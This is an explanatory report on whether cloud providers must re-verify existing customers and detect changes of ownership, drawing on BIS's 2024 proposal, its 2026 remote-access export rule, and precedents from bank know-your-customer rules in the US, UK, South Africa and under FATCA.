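# Re-verification of existing cloud accounts and changes in customer control

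## What is re-verification of a cloud customer, and why can one check at sign-up fall out of date?

A cloud account is a continuing business relationship in which a customer rents computing from a provider. The customer can be a student with a credit card or a company that uses a large part of a data center. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processing, storage or networking, and the customer runs its own software on it. The most important hardware for AI work is the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that quickly does the parallel arithmetic AI needs.

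Re-verification means checking a customer's identity again some time after the account opens. The practice comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a bank to identify its customers and maintain an understanding of them for as long as they stay. Proposals for similar duties on cloud providers tend to focus on when the account opens.

Identification means collecting details about who the customer is. Verification means checking those details against evidence, such as a passport or an entry in a company register. A rule can require one without the other. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that US providers collect names, addresses and payment details from all new customers but verify only the foreign ones.

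After an account is opened, a provider can review the customer's file on a schedule or in response to an event. A periodic refresh updates the information at fixed intervals, such as every three years. A trigger event is a change in the customer, or in how it uses the account, that prompts a review regardless of the schedule. Existing accounts are those that customers opened before an identification rule took effect. The term "re-verification" is slightly inaccurate for many of these accounts, because the check would be their first.

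Cloud providers learn little about a customer at sign-up. According to the 2024 BIS proposal, respondents to the Commerce Department's 2021 request for comments said that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a payment method. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list, compiled from conversations with providers and their privacy policies, that includes legal names, phone numbers, tax identifiers, government identity documents and IP addresses. The two descriptions are compatible because a privacy policy covers everything a company may hold across all its customers, and the company can hold much less on any one of them.

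Heim and colleagues add that customers can fake much of the identity data, but can hardly alter the billing records of which hardware they rented and for how many hours. The provider therefore has an exact record of use that updates automatically, but its record of identity may not be updated until the customer changes a payment card or someone asks for current details.

Governments want better identity records for several reasons. BIS wrote in 2024 that foreign hackers had rented American servers to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure, and were hard to track because they could quickly move to replacement servers. Another reason is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data center elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported in November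 that Chinese AI companies were trying to do this because they worried that Washington might tighten its restrictions on remote use. Some researchers also want oversight of AI development itself. Training a very capable model takes a great deal of computing, so it makes sense to look for such training at the companies that rent it out.

The reason for checking affects when a check is useful. A hacker who abandons a server after a week will be gone before any yearly re-check. An export-control official cares who owns a customer that may have had its account for years, and someone monitoring AI development cares how much computing power the customer rents.

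A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Under the 2024 BIS proposal, the threshold is 25 percent of the ownership or "substantial control". The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the customer's chain of ownership. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters can determine whether the 2026 remote-access rule applies. This BIS rule covers data centers that serve companies tied to arms-embargoed countries.

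### One account from 2022 to 2026

Fernhill, an invented US start-up, opens a cloud account in March 2022 with a work email address and a company card, and rents 8 GPUs. In January 2025 a hypothetical identification rule takes effect, covering only accounts opened from then on. In September 2025 a foreign individual buys 30 percent of Fernhill's shares. In April 2026 a US holding company owned by a group headquartered abroad buys all of Fernhill, including that individual's stake. In June 2026 Fernhill rents 800 GPUs.

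| Date | What the provider's file contains | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Company name, work email, company card, 8 GPUs | The same; the founder owns the company, though the provider has not checked |
| January 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged; the new rule does not reach the account |
| September 2025 | Unchanged | A foreign investor owns 30 percent |
| April 2026 | Unchanged | A foreign group controls Fernhill through a US holding company |
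| June 2026 | Same name, email and card; 800 GPUs | The foreign group controls a customer that rents a hundred times as much computing as in 2022 |

Throughout, the email address works and the card clears. Three separate things have nevertheless gone wrong with the file.

The provider never checked Fernhill, a gap that existed from the first day and has nothing to do with what the company did later. The 2022 file is accurate but contains little information, and the cut-off date keeps it that way. Checking existing accounts once would fix this.

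Even if the provider had been thorough in 2022 and held two genuine documents, the founder's passport and an extract from the company register, its file would be incomplete after the investment and wrong after the sale. The sale is a change of control, an event after which a different person or company can direct the customer. No check in 2022 could have revealed it, because there was nothing yet to find. Somebody has to check again later, but a three-year refresh would fall in March 2025, six months before the investor arrives, and then in March 2028, almost two years after the sale. Requiring customers to report a sale would close the gap, provided they comply.

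The jump to 800 GPUs would deserve attention even if the founder still owned every share. A provider can reasonably ask little of a customer with 8 GPUs, and any check it made then suited an account of that size. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, Fernhill's bill for a 30-day month goes from $14,400 to $1.44 million. The provider will certainly notice and will probably check whether Fernhill can pay, but a foreign group with plenty of money passes that check easily.

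A rule can address one of these problems without addressing the others. A catch-up check in January 2025 would have verified Fernhill eight months before its ownership began to change. A review triggered by the jump in use would have reached the account in June 2026, two months after the sale, and would never have exposed the group if it had stayed at 8 GPUs.

### Early proposals for continuing checks

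*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out one of the early detailed schemes and credits Microsoft and other researchers with suggesting the idea earlier. The scheme is modelled on US bank regulation, under which banks identify customers and their beneficial owners, scrutinize risky customers more closely, monitor customers on an ongoing basis, and report suspicious activity to the government.

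The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation. The suggested starting level was roughly the amount used to train leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Above that threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of beneficial owners. It would check these details against government registers and ask the customer in general terms what the computing was for.

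Egan and Heim saw that one check at the start would not be enough, because a customer who buys in stages might cross the KYC threshold long after signing a contract. They wanted providers to count chip-hours continuously, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing KYC would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, since orders this large usually go through a sales team.

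For customers already in the scheme, the provider would watch for purchases beyond the scope of the stated project and for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it was only running a finished model. These are effectively trigger events, though they are not called that, and they all concern contracts and use. The scheme's list of possible requirements includes neither a timetable for renewing ownership information nor the sale of a customer as an event to watch for.

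Fernhill could run for years without reaching such a threshold. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. With 800 of the same chips, Fernhill would need more than 18 years, and the 50 percent warning would come after about nine. Even a threshold one-fifth as high would take it nearly four years to reach. Egan and Heim would probably not count this as a failure, because they expected customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it and wanted to spare the small ones. But a scheme that waits for frontier-scale computing will miss a change of control at a mid-sized customer, which may be exactly what an export control official wants to know about.

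The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues is more explicit about existing customers. In its sample procedure, a provider makes sure it has adequately verified the identity of any customer "seeking access to or already using" hardware that can efficiently train a frontier model. Providers would spot-check less risky activity, including in response to a report or suspicious event, and continuously monitor riskier activity. They would also collect customers' declarations of purpose and compare them with what the machines were doing.

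That comparison is harder than counting chips. Classifiers in published research had distinguished AI workloads by type of model with 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data center. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high where a mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator. A provider can therefore be confident that Fernhill's use has grown a hundredfold but have only a rough idea why.

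*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still presents Egan and Heim's running total of chip-hours, with its warnings, as the way to monitor a threshold. It also points out a weakness, which is that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several providers or countries.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge enhanced KYC, which includes automated searches of corporate filings for hidden owners, to be a good screen before an export but unsuitable for ongoing monitoring. They also describe other methods, including audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers. Their judgment is about chip sales and applies only partly to cloud accounts. A chip seller largely loses track of the chips after delivery, whereas a cloud provider meters its customer's use by the hour or the second and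 can cut the customer off. But the provider is hardly better placed than the chip seller to learn that somebody has bought the customer.

Repeated checks also strengthen an old objection, that KYC at cloud providers is incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for this view. Heim and colleagues partly answered it by noting that their scheme concerns a small number of large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals' data far more strictly than companies' data. This answer is weaker for ownership checks, because a beneficial owner is an individual. If the provider had reviewed Fernhill in late 2025 using Egan and Heim's list, it would have had to collect the new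 investor's home address, date of birth and government identity number, and keep them on file for an account that was then renting 8 GPUs.

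## What do current and proposed rules say about cloud accounts that are already open?

As of December 2026, no general US rule requires cloud providers to identify their customers, whether new or existing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed one in January 2024 but appears never to have finished it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export control on overseas data centers, took effect on 19 November.

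The unfinished proposal is still worth reading closely because it is the US government's most detailed attempt to require cloud providers to identify their customers, and anyone drafting a new rule would probably start from it.

### How far the 2024 proposal reaches

The proposal was meant to carry out Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order covers accounts that are already open, since it calls for standards on verifying foreign persons in connection with "the opening of an Account or the maintenance of an existing Account".

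Under the draft, every US provider would write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), its own procedures for identifying customers, verifying their identities and keeping records. In the preamble, which explains the draft, BIS says these procedures apply to "all covered existing and prospective customers". The regulation itself is narrower. Section 7.302(d) concerns potential customers and what the provider does "prior to opening an Account", so its wording does not cover a company that has rented servers since 2022.

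This wording matters because courts generally treat a regulation's text as binding and its preamble as an aid to reading it. Other passages also suggest that BIS was mainly thinking of new customers. A provider's records would start with the evidence a customer supplied when it "first attempted to open an Account", and the cost estimate for these checks counts only new accounts. BIS used different words when it wanted to cover existing relationships. A provider could "initiate or continue" dealings with a foreign reseller (a company that rents out the provider's capacity abroad) only if the reseller had an adequate CIP. Commerce could also restrict "opening or maintaining" accounts for foreign persons linked to hacking.

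BIS's proposed section 7.302(f) makes sense only for accounts that are already open. Customers would have to report any beneficial owner they add, and providers would need a process for periodic continued verification. BIS doesn't specify an interval, so a provider could apparently choose one year or ten, as long as it could justify the choice as suited to its risks.

The draft's annual cycle applies to the CIP. Each year the provider would update its procedures to reflect new threats and services, certify to Commerce that it had done so, and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer in the previous calendar year. It could meet these requirements on time without contacting any customer who signed up before the rule.

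Section 7.304(a)(2)(ix) would put some pressure on providers to verify existing accounts, because a provider's certification would have to include an inventory of foreign customers' accounts that it has not verified. This would presumably include many older accounts, but the provider would first have to work out which of its customers are foreign. BIS was not sure that providers could do this. It asked commenters whether the details it wanted collected, such as addresses, payment sources and IP addresses, would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from others, including among current customers. Even a complete inventory would only show the government how many foreign customers' accounts were still unverified. The provider would have no deadline for verifying them, and the inventory would leave out US companies with undisclosed foreign owners.

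The preamble also says that a provider would have to verify a US customer only if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold some of its capacity to a foreign person.

BIS raised a third possible event only as a question. It asked whether a provider should have to request identifying details again when a foreign person logs in to an account that nobody has used for more than two years. Providers would also have to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used an account or the account closed, so a provider could have lawfully deleted a dormant customer's file shortly before the customer came back. That explains the choice of two years, but it doesn't help determine how often a provider should review a customer who logs in every day.

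BIS describes changes of ownership in a way that could leave a customer honestly unaware that it has something to report. The preamble refers to beneficial owners "added to the Account", but when an investor buys shares in a company, nothing is added to the company's cloud account, and the investor may never log in.

### Fernhill under the proposal

If the hypothetical January 2025 rule were the BIS draft and Fernhill's founder were American, the provider's duties would depend on how one reads the draft, because Fernhill opened its account in 2022, before the rule.

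| Event | If the rule covers only new accounts | If a change of owner brings an existing account in | If the rule covers all existing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: the rule takes effect | Nothing | Nothing | The provider collects details of Fernhill and its founder but need not verify them |
| September 2025: a foreign individual buys 30 percent | Nothing | Fernhill reports the investor, and the provider verifies who that is | Fernhill reports the investor, and the provider verifies who that is |
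| April 2026: a foreign group buys Fernhill | Nothing | Fernhill reports its new beneficial owners, and the provider verifies the foreign ones | Fernhill reports its new beneficial owners, and the provider verifies the foreign ones |
| June 2026: Fernhill goes from 8 to 800 GPUs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle reading probably fits the text best. It keeps the limit to potential customers in section 7.302(d), and it gives the duty to report new owners some effect on older accounts. It would not require providers to verify all their existing customers, because a provider can hardly continue to verify a customer it has never verified. The broadest reading fits the executive order better, and a provider that wanted to be safe might well have followed it.

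Even on the broadest reading, the draft might not cover the April 2026 sale. It counts only individuals as beneficial owners, so if thousands of shareholders own the foreign group, perhaps none of them owns 25 percent of Fernhill. The provider would then have to rely on the other half of the definition, "substantial control", and BIS was still asking commenters what that should mean.

The hundredfold growth in June 2026 does not trigger an identity check under any reading of the rules. BIS also proposed separate reports on AI training, but only when a foreign person trains a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. They would not apply to Fernhill, which is still a US company.

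The timetable is another reason to doubt that BIS planned to make providers collect details from all their existing customers. BIS expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule, and it discussed that year as time for setting up CIPs and bringing foreign resellers into compliance. On the broadest reading, a large provider would have had the same year to collect details from every existing customer. BIS offered no separate deadline or order of priority for that work. It could have reduced the burden later, since Executive Order 13984 allows Commerce to exempt particular types of account, and accounts opened before the rule could conceivably be one such type.

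### The proposal's status in late 2026

The draft rested on two executive orders. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, which contains the clause on existing accounts, so BIS could still finalize the part about providers' own customers.

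BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the draft has no legal force without one. The president also removed the basis for the draft's reseller provisions, which dealt most clearly with existing relationships, when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

The November 2026 rule does not fill the gap. It amends the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports from the United States and what may happen to them afterwards. The proposal belonged to a different part of Commerce's rules and relied on the president's emergency economic powers.

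The two texts also cover largely different businesses. The proposal covered US companies and expressly excluded their foreign subsidiaries. The November rule covers data centers abroad, whoever owns them. The proposal would have treated a Chinese company renting accelerators in Ohio from a US provider as a foreign customer. The November rule seems not to apply to that company, because the chips never left the United States.

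### What the 2026 remote-access rule controls

BIS (2026) announced in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule to stop people from renting chips to get around limits on chip shipments.

The main duty falls on companies that export advanced chips, reexport them (send them from one foreign country to another) or transfer them within a foreign country. They need a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the chips involved.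 BIS will consider license applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

"Knowledge" has a broad meaning in export law, and the 2024 BIS proposal borrowed a similar definition. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. An operator that sees signs of a Chinese parent and decides not to ask therefore takes a risk. According to the rule's summary, data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers even when they see no such signs, and this includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

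The due diligence covers more than the license requirement does. If a Chinese investor buys 10 percent of a Brazilian company, a diligent operator should discover the stake, but the company's ultimate parent is still in Brazil, so the stake alone does not require a license. BIS's summary gives no interval for repeating the due diligence. It also has none of the 2024 draft's minimum standards for what information to collect and how to handle a customer whose identity the provider cannot verify.

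The rule is much clearer than the proposal about what happens later. A company may legally export chips from the United States to a data center with no customers of concern. If the data center later starts providing significant computing power to such customers, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license, regardless of when those customers opened their accounts. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The operator therefore has a reason to monitor its customers for as long as it has the chips.

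It is less clear whether the sale of a customer counts as such a change. Suppose a Chinese group buys Fernhill in January 2027, when Fernhill's GPUs are in Malaysia and the computing involved is above the threshold. No chip moves, and the contract and user names stay the same. But from the day of the sale, the data center is providing computing power to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, which is what BIS describes. On that reading, the operator needs a license. The operator might argue that it has not started anything, since it is serving the same customer, but that looks weak against BIS's wording. It might also say that it did not know about the sale. That could be true, because nobody has to tell the data center that its customer has a new owner unless the contract requires it.

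Small accounts may matter too. Morrison Foerster reads the threshold as covering all the computing that a single data center, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies from the listed countries, so several modest customers could exceed it together. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the limit as applying to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer counts separately. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the threshold and how computing is added up toward it.

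### Services that were already running

The November rule does not exempt existing accounts. A data center that was already providing significant computing power to companies from the listed countries before publication may continue only if it obtains a license within 90 days of the effective date. Counting from 19 November 2026, the deadline is 17 February 2027, no matter how long the company has been a customer.

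The operator has to obtain the license by then, so applying in February would probably be too late. Comments close 29 days before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to adjust the rule before it affects running services.

BIS says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". The phrase is vague, but the threat matters to a business that needs to keep buying new American chips. It may also be the most practical threat against a foreign company with no assets in the United States.

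In effect, this is a one-time review of existing customers at large overseas data centers. An operator cannot know whether it needs a license unless it knows where its customers' ultimate parents are, and old customer files may not include that information. A facility with less than 12,000,000 TPP of covered chips and no links to other sites cannot exceed the threshold, no matter who its customers are, but the operator of a facility with many times that amount has to check at least its larger customers, and the smaller ones too if the threshold applies to customers combined.

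BIS had been much more lenient in the spring. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that chip sales had needed a license since November 2023 if the buyer was located in one country but had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The guidance added that, "until further notice", it did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips they already had.

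That sentence protects hardware that is already installed. It does not mention the customers who use the hardware or require operators to provide new information about anyone. The protection is also limited, because BIS can withdraw it at any time, it covers only operators who otherwise comply with export law, and the one-page document does not define "bona fide". An operator that sells remote access above the threshold to Chinese companies can hardly rely on it after 17 February 2027, but the May assurance may still hold for other operators.

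The May guidance avoided disruption but gave operators no reason to review their existing customers. The 90-day provision gives them a strong reason to do so, but very little time.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

The 90 days could be a grace period for a new duty or a last chance to comply with an old one, depending on what the law required before November 2026. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave companies from the listed countries remote access.

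In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes that before this rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips themselves would have required a license. Law firms that advise data center companies have an interest in this conclusion, but BIS's opinions are good evidence for it.

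Some supporters of the rule talk as if the practice it targets had been legal. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of "dangerous export control loopholes", and people usually call something a loophole when it is legal. But a politician's press statement is weak evidence about export law.

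BIS could answer that the 2009 and 2014 opinions were about providing a service, while the November 2023 license requirement is about shipping chips. In the May guidance, BIS applied that requirement to chips that are "for" entities with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country. If a company builds a data center abroad mainly to serve one Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" the tenant from the start, even though the tenant only rents them. The operator would reply that the chips were for itself, since it owns them and can rent them to someone else next year. The operator's argument seems stronger for a data center with hundreds of customers than for one with a single tenant on a ten-year contract.

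The May guidance had set off a similar argument about chip sales. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether the license requirement had ever had a gap. That dispute was about buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, so it does not settle the question of renting them.

Whether the service already needed a license matters to an operator deciding what to do before February, because a license application would presumably have to describe the service and its customers. If the service was always legal, the application is just paperwork, but if BIS believes it needed a license all along, the operator is giving BIS evidence of a past violation. A government that wants honest reviews of existing accounts would benefit from stating in advance how it will treat the findings.

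### The January 2026 condition on chips for China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, approaches customer checks from the chip buyer's side. BIS previously presumed it would deny licenses to sell the chips the policy covers to China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case if they meet several conditions. For example, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States.

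Under another condition in the Federal Register (2026) text, the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access. The law firm Pillsbury lists these procedures and the physical security of the chips among the requirements on end users.

This comes closer to a KYC duty for cloud accounts than the license requirement in the November rule does, but only for companies that receive chips under such a license. Unusually, it puts existing customers through the same check as new ones. If a Chinese cloud company with a million old accounts buys a batch of licensed chips, none of those customers has used the new chips yet, so the company can screen each one before granting access. It only has to screen customers who want the new hardware, and there is no need for a cut-off date based on when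 an account opened.

A US rule could borrow this approach by requiring a check before an existing customer gets access to a new class of accelerator, but it would miss customers who stay on the hardware they already have. The condition also does little about customers once they have access. "Rigorous" might well include repeated checks, but the condition specifies neither an interval nor a change of ownership that should prompt one. It is also hard to enforce, because a US agency has limited means of finding out how a company in China screens its customers.

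### The Remote Access Security Act

Both of these 2026 rules rely on controls on chips because BIS's powers cover exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the law to remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, after which it still needed to pass the Senate.

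The bill matters for existing accounts because it would let BIS control cloud use directly. A chip is shipped only once, so to regulate what happens afterward, BIS has to show that someone later transferred the chip. Cloud use is ongoing, so under the bill BIS could require a license for an existing customer's continued access without showing a transfer. It could also regulate access to data centers inside the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover.

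The bill would give the government authority but leave the details to later regulations. BIS would still have to decide what a provider must know about a customer who signed up years ago, how often the provider must ask again, and how long the customer's service may continue while the provider gets the information.

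## What happened when banks, phone companies and company registers had to identify existing customers?

Banks, phone companies and company registers have all introduced identity checks when they already had customers, often millions. Some regulators exempted existing customers, others told firms to start with the riskiest or the largest, and a few required all customers to identify themselves. The results are easiest to measure where all customers had to do so, because somebody then had to count those who failed to comply.

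### US banks exempt the customers they know

The 2024 BIS proposal takes the name "Customer Identification Program" from banking. Banks have had to run such programs since the US Treasury and other financial regulators jointly issued the rule *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003). According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2003), which supervises national banks, the rule came out on 9 May 2003 and banks had until 1 October to comply.

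The US rule on identifying bank customers hardly applies to people who already had accounts. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a "customer" as a person who opens a new account, so someone who opened a checking account in 1985 and never opened another is outside the rule, regardless of what the bank knows about them. A person who opens another account at the same bank is also exempt if the bank has "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of the person".

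The regulators' 2002 draft, published on GovInfo, let a bank skip the check only if it had already verified the person by procedures consistent with the new rule and still believed it knew who they were. The final rule is less strict and requires only that belief. Regulators have accepted an active, long-standing relationship as grounds for the belief, shown by evidence such as years of account statements and repaid loans, but they warned that this might not be enough for high-risk customers.

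A long relationship is decent evidence of an individual's identity, because an individual stays the same person for life, but it is much poorer evidence of who controls a company. By April 2026 Fernhill had paid its cloud bills for four years. Its provider could reasonably have believed that the customer was Fernhill, and would have been right, but would still not have noticed the foreign group.

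Banks also have more occasions than cloud providers to check who a customer is. When a customer with a checking account wants a mortgage, they open a new account, and the bank has to decide whether it knows who they are. Fernhill, by contrast, went from 8 GPUs to 800 without opening a new account.

The exemption also covered only a small part of what banks had to do. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of anti-money-laundering rules, states in *Interagency Interpretive Guidance Customer Identification* that an identification program does not satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. US cloud providers have no comparable set of duties, so a cloud rule that copied only the exemption would leave old cloud accounts less protected than old bank accounts.

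FinCEN used a cut-off date when it extended the checks to the people behind companies. Its beneficial-ownership rule, published in May 2016, required banks to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a company and one person who controlled it, but only for accounts opened from 11 May 2018. For older accounts, banks had to get ownership details only if they found signs of a change during ordinary monitoring. The two years' notice gave banks time to rebuild their forms and systems, but a company that wanted to hide its owners could open an account before the rule applied.

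Neither rule required banks to report how many existing customers they left unchecked, so it is hard to tell what banks missed because of the exemptions or how much money they saved.

### Britain and the FATF leave the order to risk

Britain introduced compulsory money-laundering checks on 1 April 1994, when its banks already had many customers. In 2002 six banks (Abbey National, Barclays, HBOS, HSBC, Lloyds TSB and Royal Bank of Scotland) announced that they would reconfirm the identities of all existing clients. According to i-law, a legal information service, the banks said this went well beyond what UK law required.

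The banks planned to confirm their customers' identities in order of risk. In Risk.net's *UK watchdog welcomes banks' decision to confirm customer identity*, Carol Sergeant of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, supported this approach. She explained that some customers had joined before 1994 and others later, when checks were less effective. The second group is relevant to cloud computing because a provider may also have checked a customer years ago by a method that nobody would now accept.

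The FSA then considered making every financial firm do the same, but dropped the idea in July 2003 after a study by the accountants PwC. Accountancy Age's *FSA abandons laundering checking plans* (2003) reported that the checks would have cost the industry about £170 million, mostly for staff time and computer systems, and that millions of people would have had to produce identity documents. The decision covered every type of firm the FSA regulated, according to CU Times' *UK credit unions not required to check members IDs* (2003), but the FSA still expected firms to have effective controls against money laundering.

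The £170 million figure comes from a secondary source. The benefits it was compared with were probably smaller than they would have been a few years earlier, because the six largest banks had already promised to check their old customers. Other financial firms made a similar argument at the time, saying the real problem lay with the clearing banks, which run most people's everyday accounts. A cloud regulator could make this argument only if the large providers had made a similar promise.

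International standards reached a similar result. In a 2002 consultation, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, raised the possibility of requiring banks to confirm the identity of every customer, i-law reported. It adopted a weaker standard, now FATF Recommendation 10, under which countries should make banks apply customer checks to all new customers, and to existing ones on the basis of "materiality and risk" and at "appropriate times". In deciding when to check an existing customer, a bank should consider whether and when it did so before, and whether the information it got was adequate.

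Recommendation 10 sets no deadline or threshold for identifying existing customers. Countries and banks choose their own, so the standard is easy to adopt and meet. It also depends on banks being able to tell which customers are risky. Banks had years of laundering cases to learn from and records of where each customer's money came from and went. A cloud provider has little besides usage records to base a risk rating on.

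### FATCA sorts old accounts by size

A bank can measure an account's size more easily than its risk. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a US law of 2010, makes banks in other countries find and report accounts held by US taxpayers, including accounts opened long before the law. The US Treasury's standard agreement with other governments sorts those existing accounts by balance on 30 June 2014.

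| Existing account | Balance on 30 June 2014 | What the bank had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $50,000 or less | Nothing | None |
| Individual | Over $50,000, up to $1 million | Search its electronic records for signs of a US link | 30 June 2016 |
| Individual | Over $1 million | Search electronic records and, where those had gaps, paper files; ask the client's relationship manager | 30 June 2015 |
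| Company | $250,000 or less | Nothing until the balance passes $1 million at the end of a year | Six months after the end of that year |
| Company | Over $250,000 | Find out whether the company, or in some cases the people controlling it, are American | 30 June 2016 |

For individuals, the bank first searched its own records for a US birthplace, address or phone number, or a standing instruction to send money to the United States. It contacted the customer only if it found one of these, so millions of people never heard from their bank about it. The bank also had to add together the balances of accounts that its computers could link by client number or tax number, so a customer could not easily stay under a threshold by splitting money among accounts at the same bank.

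The search worked because a bank's files often contain evidence that a customer is American. The same kind of search would have missed Fernhill's sale, because a cloud provider's files usually contain no evidence of a new foreign owner.

The size bands would suit a cloud rule better than the search would, though the timing would need to change. If a rule applied the company bands to yearly spending, the provider could ignore Fernhill while it used 8 GPUs and spent about $173,000 a year. In June 2026 alone, Fernhill spends more than $1 million. On FATCA's timetable, the provider would then have until 30 June 2027 to look into the account, 14 months after the foreign group took over. Yearly measurement is reasonable for bank balances, but a cloud customer can rent hundreds of accelerators for just a month.

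### South Africa tries to identify everybody

South Africa's parliament passed the Financial Intelligence Centre Act, known as FICA, in November 2001. Banks had to verify new clients from 30 June 2003 and had another year to verify existing ones. After 30 June 2004, it would be illegal for a bank to carry out a transaction for an existing client it had not verified.

South African banks could not finish identifying their existing clients in time. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Exemption from section 21(2), 2004* (2004), they told the government that they expected to be unable to deal legally with large numbers of clients from 1 July. Banks alone had 17 million accounts to check, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fica'd to death* (2006). Thirteen days before the deadline, the finance minister, Trevor Manuel, gave them a staged extension in his *Statement on the Identification of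 Existing Clients* (2004).

| New deadline for banks | Existing clients to verify by then |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2004 | All trusts and partnerships; the 20 percent of individuals and 20 percent of companies with the largest monthly transactions |
| 31 December 2004 | All other high-risk clients |
| 31 May 2005 | The half of medium-risk clients with the largest transactions |
| 30 September 2005 | The other medium-risk clients |
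| 30 September 2006 | Low-risk clients |

Banks had until the end of July 2004 to design their own risk categories that satisfied the Registrar of Banks. They also had to report their progress every three months. The Mail & Guardian's *Deadline for bank ID verification extended* (2004) said the lowest-risk group included people who never had more than 25,000 rand in their accounts and kept within daily limits on deposits and withdrawals.

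The conditions attached to the extension are at least as useful to a cloud regulator as the dates. A bank had to verify a low- or medium-risk client first, without waiting for the scheduled deadline, if there was "a material change in the relationship" or if the client wanted a transaction that fitted only a higher risk class. In the meantime, the bank had to compare the details it held on these clients with outside databases and examine more closely the transactions of anyone whose details it could not confirm. For Fernhill, the transaction condition would have required a check before the provider handed over 800 GPUs. The material-change condition might have covered the sale, if the provider had found out about it.

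The government enforced the new dates. On 29 October 2004 the Financial Intelligence Centre, which administers the act, told banks to stop transactions for clients in the first group who had not cooperated (*FIC Media Release on the Enforcement of the 31 October 2004 Deadline*, 2004). RegAlert's *Enforcement of the 31 October 2004 Deadline for Client Identification and Verification* (2004) reports that a circular from the Registrar of Banks gave banks until 15 November to do this and until 18 November to report the accounts they had frozen. Another circular, also summarized by RegAlert, required banks to stop dealing with uncooperative medium-risk clients after 9 October 2005.

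Freezing an account also affected people who were not part of the check. Shortly before the last deadline, the City of Johannesburg's *City of Joburg reminds customers to adhere to FICA requirements* (2006) warned residents that banks might return the debit orders for their municipal bills.

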